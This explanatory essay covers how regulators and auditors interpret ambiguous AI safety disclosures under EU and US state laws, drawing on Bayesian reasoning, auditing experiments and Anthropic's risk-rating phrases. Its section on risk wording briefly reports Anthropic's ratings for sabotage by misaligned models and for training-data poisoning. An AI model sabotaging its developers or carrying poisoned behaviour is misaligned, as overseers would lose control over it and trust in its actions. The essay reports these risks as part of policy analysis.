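# How regulators and auditors interpret ambiguous AI safety disclosures

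## What AI developers disclose and who has to interpret it

A disclosure is any document in which a developer of advanced AI models states facts, test results, judgements or commitments about the safety of its models. Some disclosures set out rules the company has made for itself, while others report tests or argue that a particular risk is low. The company that writes a disclosure is the discloser, and the regulator, auditor, outside reviewer or watchdog who must decide what it means is the reader. Until 2025 nearly all disclosure was voluntary. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require much of it, so officials have to make decisions that depend on wording the companies chose.

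Suppose a company releases a model and reports that it "found no evidence that the model gives meaningful help with building a biological weapon." A regulator may take this to mean that the company ran tests capable of revealing such help and the model gave none, which leaves her little reason to ask for more. Or she may take it to mean only that the tests the company happened to run found nothing, which could be true even if the tests were two short quizzes. She should then ask what the tests were before relying on the statement.

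That line is invented, but lawmakers face the same difficulty. In May 2026, while Illinois was debating its AI bill, Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified about what three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that their models could provide meaningful assistance in building a biological weapon. "Could" fits whether a company's tests showed such assistance or were too weak to rule it out. A legislator who heard only the testimony had no way to tell which the developers had meant.

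### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Frameworks consist mainly of promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". Someone at the company has to judge whether a model can do X, so even a firm promise usually depends on that judgement.

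A system card is the report a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A model card is an older and usually shorter form. System cards mix facts, such as the release date, with measurements, such as test scores, judgements, such as the conclusion that the model stays below a threshold, and promises, such as continued monitoring after release, often on the same page.

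Evaluation results are measurements published in system cards or separately by outside testers. Even an exact score can be ambiguous, because it depends on which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and whether the safeguards were on. When a disclosure gives only the score, readers have to judge for themselves what it implies about danger.

In a risk report, the developer uses evidence to argue that a given risk is at a stated level. The evidence consists of facts and measurements, but the conclusion is a judgement, so a reader can accept all of the evidence and still reject the conclusion.

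An official can check a disclosed fact against a record and, given the set-up, have someone repeat a measurement. A promise is harder to check because she must first decide what would count as breaking it, and that decision can have legal consequences. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state thus holds the company to rules the company wrote, so an argument about a loosely worded paragraph in the framework can become an argument about whether the company broke the law.

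### Who reads the disclosures, and with what powers

The three state laws share a template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They address catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The European law has a different structure and covers more models. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

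| Law | What the developer must disclose | Who checks it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and serious-incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models, with evidence of risk assessment | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
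| New York, RAISE Act | The same kinds of document, plus registration with the state | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same kinds of document, plus a yearly disclosure statement and an independent audit report | A private auditor; the state emergency management agency; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

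The AI Office has the widest power of these readers to investigate beyond what a document says. Under the AI Act, it can demand documentation and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which adds detail to the Act's requirements, send the office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. Much of what the office reads is never public. If a document is unclear, the office can ask the developer about it, and the EU sent developers requests for information in 2026.

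California relies more on the published text. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report with a new model, covering facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the duty. The Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The statute requires that office to review incident reports, but not frameworks or system cards. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New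 Compliance Frameworks* (2026). To bring a case, the Attorney General would have to interpret the frameworks and system cards.

California has not settled how much detail a developer's framework must contain. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described requirements that companies could fill in as best practices formed. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still listed the required level of detail among the choices facing the state. Stricter rules may follow, as an expert group convened by Governor Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing and state-set baseline standards in November 2026 (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). California has also passed two laws on who may act as an AI auditor, but neither requires developers to hire one (Mondaq, *California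 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

New York has specified more explicitly who must interpret the disclosures. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and then send DIGIT summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, with quarterly deadlines under the department's current guidance. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported in November that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The Attorney General can seek penalties for missing reports or false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

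The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the developer may require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive a redacted copy of the report, so the officials who can act on the audit may know less than the auditor.

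TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The Act requires generally accepted auditing standards and demonstrated competence, which answers part of the complaint. But TechNet seems to be right that a gap remains, because the Act does not specify how an auditor should read a framework whose thresholds the developer defined in its own words.

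No federal agency has a comparable role in interpreting these disclosures. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can use its general power over deceptive practices to pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, according to a September CNA explainer. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes.

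Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also need the developer's consent to study an unreleased model or internal records, and the developer can set conditions on what they see and publish. Journalists and watchdog groups usually have only the published text, but all three states let members of the public report a suspected critical safety incident to officials.

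### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

A statement is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the statute leaves undefined. Engineers might notice strange behaviour on 1 March, and the company might conclude on 25 March that it was a critical safety incident. The report would be due by 16 March if discovery means noticing the behaviour, or by 9 April if it means recognising it as a critical safety incident. Illinois removes most of this ambiguity by starting its 72-hour clock when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Company documents can also be ambiguous, and the dispute over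 whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex centred on such an ambiguity.

A vague statement, unlike an ambiguous one, has a single meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary. For example, the state laws require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. Correcting a typing error in the model's instructions clearly falls outside that phrase, and a long new training run clearly falls inside it, but careful people will disagree about cases in between. Asking the author which meaning was intended does not help much, because there is only one. SB 53 leaves the developer to draw the line and requires its framework to describe how it does so.

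An omission is missing information that the reader needs to interpret what the document does contain. Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 30 per cent of a set of questions about dangerous pathogens, without stating whether the model's training to refuse such questions was active. If it was, the score may reflect the safeguards more than the model's knowledge. Readers will tend to assume that it was or wasn't active, perhaps without noticing. Redactions are a milder case because California and Illinois both require a developer that removes information to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, so the reader at least knows that a gap exists.

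### Divergence of meaning and disagreement among readers

Divergence of meaning is the difference between what a discloser meant by a statement and what a reader took it to mean. This difference matters legally in California and Illinois. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A court applying these rules would probably have to consider both what the statement conveyed to its readers and what the developer honestly meant.

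Whether readers disagree is a separate question from whether they are right, and it is much easier to answer. The Illinois Act is a small example, although it is a statute and not a company's disclosure. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates the incident-reporting and whistleblower duties to 1 January 2028, while The Paypers expects developers to face overlapping New York and Illinois reporting obligations from the start of 2027. Comparing the two accounts is enough to show that they conflict, but finding out which is right requires reading the Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and attaches the 2028 date to the framework and the audit, without postponing incident reporting.

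The people who write a company's disclosure know what they meant, but once a dispute begins they have a stake in the answer. Researchers can seldom obtain an independent record of the intended meaning. They can give one document to several readers and count how often they agree, so most of the available data measure disagreement among readers rather than divergence between what the company meant and what readers understood.

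How much reviewers disagree is only loosely related to how many of them misread the company. If six of ten reviewers read a sentence one way, four read it in an incompatible way, and the company meant a single thing by it, then at least four have misread it, and all ten have if the company meant neither. In general, if the largest group of agreeing readers makes up a share *p* of the total, the share who misread the company is between 1 − *p* and 1. When everyone agrees, the lower limit is zero, but it is still possible that everyone is wrong. Readers who share a profession, or the same opinion of the company, could easily make the same mistake.

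The calculation also assumes that the discloser meant one definite thing, which may not be true. Several teams can contribute to a system card, and a company may choose a vague phrase because its staff did not agree on a more precise one.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing regulators' interpretations of AI safety reports with the developers' own. The closest experimental evidence comes from financial auditing, risk communication and psychology, where the readers and documents are different.

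## How a reader's expectations change what a statement is taken to mean

When a company says it "found no evidence" that its model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon, it may mean that tests capable of revealing such help found none (the strong reading) or only that the tests it happened to run found none (the weak reading). A regulator has to act on one of these readings, and her choice depends partly on what she already believed about the company and its model.

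### Interpretation as inference

Bayes' theorem gives the standard account of how the words and the reader's prior expectation ought to combine:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The probability that a company meant a particular thing is proportional to the probability the reader gave that meaning beforehand, times the probability that the company would have used those words to express it. With only two possible meanings, one strong and one weak, the calculation is easiest in odds. The reader multiplies her prior odds on the strong meaning by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the company would be to use those words if it meant the strong claim than if it meant the weak one.

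Suppose a trusting reader starts with a probability of 0.8 on the strong reading (odds of 4 to 1) and a sceptic starts with 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4). If the sentence fits both readings equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither reader's probability changes. If the company rewrites the sentence so that the wording favours the strong reading 9 to 1, the trusting reader's odds rise to 36 to 1 (a probability of about 0.97) and the sceptic's rise to 2.25 to 1 (about 0.69).

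| Probability on the strong reading | Before reading | Wording fits both equally | Wording favours it 9 to 1 | Wording favours it 76 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The trusting reader's odds are sixteen times the sceptic's in every column, because the wording multiplies both by the same number. Clear wording moves both readers' probabilities towards 1, which narrows the gap between them without closing it. To raise the sceptic's probability to 0.95, the company would need wording that favours the strong reading 76 to 1.

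A sentence that good is hard to write. "Outside experts confirmed that our tests detect such help in a model known to give it" comes close, since a company that had run only two short quizzes would have to lie to write it. But the likelihood ratio then depends on how willing the reader thinks the company is to lie or stretch the truth, and the table assumes that both readers agree on this. If the sceptic thinks the new wording favours the strong reading only 2 to 1, she ends at 0.33 while the trusting reader still reaches 0.97. This leaves them slightly further apart than before the company clarified anything.

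Regulators presumably don't do this calculation explicitly, but the model shows where a reader's expectations can properly enter, and it separates three processes that are easy to lump together as "bias". The first, using background knowledge to resolve an ambiguity, is legitimate and enters the model as the prior. The second, judging welcome evidence less strictly, is a mistake about the likelihood, because the reader credits a result with more support than the test behind it could provide. The third, choosing the reading that suits one's interest, depends on the consequences of the reading, which the model doesn't include.

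### Background knowledge and the meaning of "chance"

The clearest evidence on background knowledge comes from psychology experiments with probability words, none of which involved AI. In rain forecasts, the US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to use "chance" only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50 per cent, so they should have had an unusually fixed idea of the word. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave professional forecasters medical statements containing such words. On average, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39 per cent in a statement about whether a soccer player's twisted ankle had a sprain and not a fracture, but 18 per cent in one about whether a flu shot would have life-threatening effects (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995, *A review of human linguistic probability processing*).

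The difference follows the base rate, which is how common the event is. Sprains are common and deadly reactions to flu shots are rare. Medical statements differ in other ways too, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which students judged matched scenarios with similar content. These differed only in how probable the event was beforehand, which a separate group had rated. Students took "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to be likelier in December than in October. Their answers looked like some kind of average of the word's usual meaning and the base rate. Their readings of neutral words such as "possible" and words for high probabilities shifted a good deal with the base rate, while their readings of words such as "rarely" shifted much less.

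The inference model supports lowering the estimate for a rarer event, even though this looks like misreading. A reader who sees "chance" doesn't know which number the forecaster had in mind, and a forecaster is less likely to have meant 0.39 for a deadly reaction than for a sprain. If the forecaster had stated a number that already allowed for the event's rarity, lowering it would be a mistake, because the reader would be counting the rarity twice.

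The experiment with forecasters shows that people trained on a fixed definition do not automatically apply it to a new subject. This matters for an official who comes to AI from medicine or finance and brings that field's sense of "possible". Wallsten and Budescu concluded from the forecasters' answers that meanings "cannot be legislated", which seems too strong because the official scale covered rain and the forecasters were reading about ankles and vaccines.

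Context can make readers disagree more about what a probability term means. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes a study in which the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom had political forecasters translate 14 common probability terms into numbers, first in isolation and then inside paragraphs from reports that their own organisation had published. For most of the terms, the forecasters disagreed more when they had the paragraph. Beyth-Marom suggested that the paragraphs contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", which also needed interpreting. The forecasters might also have given their own judgement of the event instead of interpreting the author's, or let how desirable the outcome was affect the number. Any of these could happen when a regulator reads "the model could assist" in a paragraph about "sophisticated actors" and "serious harm".

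Writers may not adjust for how common a danger is, as readers do. US accounting rules use words such as "probable" to decide when a company must record a possible loss, and *Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5* describes an experiment in which accounting students matched numbers to those words. The base rate of default affected how uncertain the students thought a default was, but not which word they chose for a given number. If people who write safety disclosures do the same, a company would use "possible" for the same probability whatever the danger, while its readers would take the word to mean a higher probability for dangers they thought were more common. This is a guess about disclosers, because the students were novices and the task was about loan defaults.

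The "could" in Scott Wisor's Illinois testimony is the kind of neutral word whose interpretation shifted most with readers' expectations in these experiments. A legislator who already thought the leading models were dangerous would probably have taken it to mean a higher probability than a colleague who thought them harmless. Neither would have misread the word, and the testimony would have left their disagreement about the danger largely unchanged.

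### Judging congenial evidence less strictly

A reader's expectations can also affect how hard she looks for flaws. In the best-known experiment on this, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 48 Stanford undergraduates, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and gave each student two invented studies. One study found that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students read each study's result, then its method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had conducted each study.

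Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the one that found none −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. The researchers varied which research method went with which finding, so the gap cannot come from one method being better than the other. The same mixed evidence apparently made the two groups disagree more. After reading both studies, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more supportive, and opponents reported becoming 1.7 points less supportive.

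Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their prior beliefs, search harder for ways to refute them, and judge them to be weaker. A reader who does this needn't be dishonest. Each flaw she finds may be real, but she hasn't looked as hard for flaws in the arguments she already agrees with.

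The claim that readers rate studies more highly when the results support their views has held up well since 1979. Researchers repeated the original procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points above the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points above, compared with 3.1 and 1.8 in the original. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation across four studies of controversial issues.

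The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up much less well. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed, which people don't report very reliably. Several later teams measured opinions before and after reading instead, and by 2020 none of these replications had found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called genuine polarization "real but infrequent". The original study also had no comparison group. The 2014 researchers randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, and both supporters and opponents moved towards whichever side the evidence favoured.

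A regulator may sincerely call a company's tests poor and still be more inclined to believe the system card's conclusion after reading it. Her written assessment of the evidence's quality is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the evidence changed her mind.

Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, tested practising auditors rather than students with opinions about the death penalty. An auditor's job is closer to that of someone checking a safety disclosure. In an analytical procedure, an auditor checks a client's figure against one calculated from other data. The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the US audit profession at the time, had found that in about 20 per cent of the cases where auditors relied mainly on such a procedure, it was too weak to support the assurance they needed.

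In one experiment, 67 audit seniors with nearly three years' experience on average checked the interest income of an invented bank. They first used a crude procedure, multiplying the year's average loan balance by an average interest rate. The experimenters rearranged some of the underlying quarterly figures so that the result differed from the bank's figure by $146,200 for about half of the auditors and by $792,300 for the rest. Only the larger gap exceeded $525,000, the size at which an error would matter. The auditors then rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7.

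The procedure was equally crude in both groups, so its result should not have changed the rating. But auditors who saw no significant difference gave the procedure an average of 3.9, while those who saw a significant one gave it 2.9. Both groups then ran a more detailed check, by quarter and type of loan, which indicated a serious error in the accounts. When they rated the crude procedure again, the averages were 2.7 and 2.8. The auditors who had first seen a reassuring result could recognise the procedure's weakness, but they did not take it fully into account until the detailed check prompted them to. Overrating the procedure also affected their view of the accounts. They put the likelihood of a serious error at 11 per cent after the crude check and 48 per cent after the detailed one.

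In one group, the detailed check agreed with the crude one, yet the auditors' rating of the crude procedure fell from 3.7 to 3.1. This suggests that the auditors had not thought hard about the procedure the first time. It also counts against a possible defence of the reassured auditors, which is that an auditor with good reason to expect clean accounts can trust a test a little more when it comes back clean. On that defence, the agreement between the two checks should have raised the crude procedure's rating.

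In a second experiment, Glover and colleagues asked half of a new group of 84 auditors to list one or more weaknesses of the procedure before they calculated anything. These auditors rated it 3.3, against 4.1 from the others. The question helped, but their rating was still higher than the 2.7 or 2.8 that auditors in the first experiment gave after running the detailed check. The same question made almost no difference among 90 auditing students, who gave 2.8 with it and 2.9 without it. The experimenters explain that a reader can only list weaknesses she knows about. The auditors in both experiments came from one large firm and worked without the colleagues who would normally review their judgements. However, the Public Oversight Board found the same over-reliance in real audit files that had been reviewed.

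"We found no evidence of dangerous capability" corresponds to the auditors' "no significant difference". A reader who expects a model to be safe may trust two short tests more if they find nothing than if they find something. If the parallel holds, then before she looks at the scores, someone who knows enough about testing should work out what the tests could have detected.

### Choosing the reading that suits one's interest

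Most auditors in Glover and colleagues' study preferred a particular result as well as expecting one. When the researchers asked 68 other auditors which result an auditor would rather see, 56 chose no significant difference, mostly because it meant less work. The main experiment cannot separate the effect of preference from that of expectation, because both favored the reassuring answer.

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, came closer to isolating the effect of auditors' self-interest. They asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, meaning one that presents the client's position more favourably. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated", a vague phrase in the relevant accounting standard. The researchers varied the engagement risk, which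 is roughly the risk of harm to the auditor from being associated with the client, such as through lawsuits. They also varied whether, under the applicable standard, an amount that could be reasonably estimated justified the aggressive method or the conservative one.

With moderate risk, the auditors allowed the aggressive method, and with high risk they required the conservative one. In each case they justified the choice by their interpretation of the standard, so the convenient reading of the phrase changed from cell to cell:

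| Engagement risk | "Reasonably estimated" justifies the aggressive method | "Reasonably estimated" justifies the conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Auditors inclined to say the amount can be estimated | Auditors inclined to say it cannot |
| High | Auditors inclined to say it cannot | Auditors inclined to say the amount can be estimated |

The design is persuasive because it switches the standards. If auditors were just generous or strict about what counts as an estimate, they would have read the phrase the same way under both standards. Instead, their reading changed to support the conclusion they had reason to prefer. A careful auditor should collect more evidence when a client is risky, but it is harder to see why the danger of a lawsuit should change whether a given amount can be estimated.

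People also adjust their own words to suit a conclusion. Earlier research had found that people assess probabilities almost identically in words and in numbers. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, expected the two to differ when people wanted to reach a particular conclusion, and his experiment in an accounting setting supported this. Piercey describes how people can "word-smith" several attributes of a phrase to justify the conclusion they prefer. This evidence concerns people who write down an assessment, so it applies most directly to companies and to auditors drafting their reports. It also applies to regulators when they have to put their own reading of a disclosure into words.

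Illinois will require private auditors, who will be placed much like Hackenbrack and Nelson's participants, since the developer they judge will also be their client. Auditors who want to keep the client would lean towards a generous reading, but those who fear being the firm that approved a model shortly before a disaster would lean towards a harsh one. A government office might also read more harshly if the public criticised it for being too lenient. The accounting experiment found that self-interest could push in both directions, so a strict reading does not prove that the reader was impartial.

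### When readers can rationally move apart

Two officials can read the same system card and the trusting one can become more confident in the company while the sceptical one becomes less confident, without either being biased. Jern, Chang and Kemp showed this in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how several uncertain things depend on one another, to find cases in which two readers with opposed beliefs should both strengthen them after seeing the same data, and others in which both should weaken them. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), they found such divergence to be "relatively common" among the models they considered.

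In an invented example, two readers see a company's emphatic reassurance about its tests. They agree that a candid company would publish one with probability 0.9 after strong test results and 0.1 after weak ones. They also agree that a company concerned mainly with its image would publish one with probability 0.4 after strong results, since it could release the results instead, and 0.8 after weak ones. They disagree about which kind of company this is. The trusting reader puts the probability that it is candid at 0.9, and the sceptic puts it at 0.1.

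The trusting reader gives the reassurance a probability of 0.85 if the tests were strong (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 0.17 if they were weak, so it favours strong tests 5 to 1. The sceptic gives it 0.45 and 0.73, so for them it is evidence against strong tests. If the two readers start with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 that the tests were strong, as before, the trusting reader's rises to about 0.95 and the sceptic's falls to about 0.13, although both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same sentence.

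The same reasoning weakens the usual interpretation of the death-penalty experiment. A student with good grounds for believing in deterrence has some reason to suspect a study that finds none, just as a physicist would suspect a study that found a perpetual-motion machine. Rating that study lower is not irrational in itself. It becomes a mistake if she discounts the study because of her belief and then counts the other study as independent support for the same belief.

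This defence has a limit. Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, *predictable* polarization is irrational whatever the reader's background beliefs. Before she reads, her belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The sceptic in the example satisfies this condition. If the company had published no reassurance, her probability of strong tests would have risen from 0.20 to about 0.34, and the weighted average over the two outcomes is 0.20. She can't rationally expect to become more suspicious whether or not the company publishes a reassurance.

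Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and thinks that some predictable polarization is rational. He argues that evidence is sometimes harder to interpret in one direction than in the other. A reader who searches a set of tests for a flaw and finds one knows the tests are flawed, but if she finds none, she can't tell whether the tests are sound or she missed something. Dorst supports the idea with an experiment and simulations. If he is right, a regulator who is good at finding flaws could gradually become more distrustful without reasoning badly, and the standard condition would be too strict as a test of bias. It would still be odd if no possible document could reassure her.

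### Telling bias from reasonable distrust

A regulator's low opinion of a company, or her disagreement with a colleague, is therefore poor evidence of bias. The auditing experiments suggest a better check, which is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the reading changes. Glover and colleagues changed a test's result but not its quality, and Hackenbrack and Nelson changed the auditor's stake. A regulator can similarly ask whether she would accept the same test if it had shown danger, and whether she would read "significant" the same way if that reading created no extra work for her office.

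Changing the name of the company is less decisive, because the name can be informative. Suppose outsiders have checked ten earlier statements by a company and found that six rested on strong tests and four on weak ones. A prior of about 0.6 that the eleventh rests on strong tests would then be reasonable, and a higher prior would be reasonable for a rival whose statements had all rested on strong tests. A prior of 0.2 would need other evidence, such as a change of management or a leaked memo. Without such evidence, the regulator would be distrusting the company more than its record justifies, though the record does justify some distrust.

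A reasonable sceptic should also be able to say what evidence would reduce her distrust. If she doubts that a company's tests could detect help with a biological weapon, that evidence might be a demonstration that the same tests catch a model known to give such help. If the company supplies it and she moves towards the strong reading, even only as far as the 0.69 in the first example, she is behaving as a sceptic should under the model. If she instead keeps finding new reasons to stay at 0.2 as each earlier one is answered, her doubt is more likely to come from her own attitude than from the wording.

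An outsider can seldom run these checks on a real decision, because the regulator reads each document once and already knows who wrote it. An agency could still give the same passage to two officials and hide the results from one, or have officials write down their opinion of a test's design before they see the scores. It could then compare their later reading with a record that the published decision alone does not provide.

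## Words for how likely and how serious a risk is

The AI developer Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks from its models in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, without giving percentages. It rated both the risk of sabotage by the models themselves and the risk of their helping with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low", and the risk of help with novel kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A regulator who accepts all of Anthropic's evidence still has to decide how much risk "very low" allows and whether that much is acceptable.

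### What the phrases leave open

Anthropic's sabotage rating covers catastrophes that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, "substantially enabled" by acting in misaligned ways. Misaligned actions are roughly those that conflict with what the model's developers intended. This narrows down the event a good deal, but "catastrophic" could still mislead an official. Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. An official with California's threshold of 50 deaths in mind might think the "very low" rating covers an accident that kills 60 people, when Anthropic was rating something far larger.

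The sentence also gives no time period, although a given probability per month is a much greater risk than the same probability per decade. Anthropic is more explicit about what it compares the risk with. It distinguishes marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. But it believes "very low but not negligible" fits both. Absolute risk should normally be larger, perhaps by several times, so the phrase has to cover a fairly wide range.

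Words for seriousness cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that there is no "significant risk" of Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. "Significant" describes how likely the actions are, while "significantly" describes how much they would matter, and the reader has to decide what threshold each word implies.

"Significant uplift" is a common phrase in discussions of weapons risk, where uplift means the extra help a person gets from a model. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. A writer may call this uplift significant because the chance has tripled, while a reader may disagree because it has risen by only two percentage points. The 1 per cent starting figure also depends on what the novice would otherwise have had, such as a search engine, a textbook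 or last year's model.

Anthropic's February report gives a proportional increase of 50 per cent or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The figure helps, but readers also need the baseline, because a 50 per cent increase could raise a probability from 0.1 per cent to 0.15 per cent or from 10 per cent to 15 per cent.

"Cannot rule out" is the least informative of these phrases. Anthropic writes that it has safeguards against most ways of tampering with a model's training, such as poisoning the data, but "cannot rule them out definitively". Taken literally, this excludes only a probability of zero, so a company could truthfully write it about a one-in-a-million event or a 40 per cent one. Readers will usually infer a probability higher than one in a million, since a company has little reason to mention a possibility that nobody takes seriously.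 Their estimate will depend on how dangerous they already thought the model was.

Changes in wording from one report to the next are also hard to interpret. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk. By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the word "completely", which could mean that the risk had risen slightly or that someone had edited the sentence for style. Anthropic later rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for its earlier models, so readers knew the direction of the change but not its size.

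Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic evidently treats these as separate levels, but not every reader had done so. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) had reported that Anthropic considered the sabotage risk "low, but not negligible", leaving out the "very".

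The August rating also covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company defined risk as expected catastrophic harm, which multiplies the two. A fairly likely disaster and a much less likely but much worse one can therefore have the same rating. Anthropic argued that its evidence supported "very low" for the main category of risk, but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Someone who reads the new rating as a higher best estimate has probably misunderstood it. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons was clearer because it kept uncertainty separate from the risk level.

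Reviewers can argue about such a rating without settling how large the risk is. For example, METR (2026) did not think the February report adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research, but a reader could agree with METR and still not know what probability either side had in mind.

### How researchers measure the meaning of a phrase

Researchers usually ask people what percentage corresponds to a phrase, according to the review of the psychology literature in Doupnik and Richter's *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*. These point estimates are easy to average and compare, but a person who thinks "very low" covers a range has to pick one number from it. Researchers can also ask for the lowest probability at which the phrase applies. This minimum threshold suits rules that impose a duty once something becomes "probable".

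A membership function describes the whole range. It gives every probability *p* a value μ(*p*) between 0 and 1 for how well the phrase fits. One reader's function for "very low" might have these values:

μ(0.1%) = 1, μ(2%) = 0.6, μ(5%) = 0.2, μ(20%) = 0

The values are degrees of fit, not probabilities, so they needn't add up to 1. This reader thinks "very low" describes 0.1 per cent perfectly, 2 per cent passably and 20 per cent not at all.

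The method matters because people's answers can differ for two reasons. They may attach different meanings to a phrase, or they may share one vague meaning and pick different points within it. Two auditors with exactly the function above could give point estimates of 0.1 and 2 per cent, which a survey would record as a twentyfold disagreement. A common verbal definition would change little for them because they need a boundary.

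In a 1985 study by Jiambalvo and Wilner, auditors gave considerably different numerical ranges for accounting terms. The analysis implied that the ranges varied because the auditors interpreted the words differently, not because they were unable to express their beliefs as probabilities.

### What auditors take the phrases to mean

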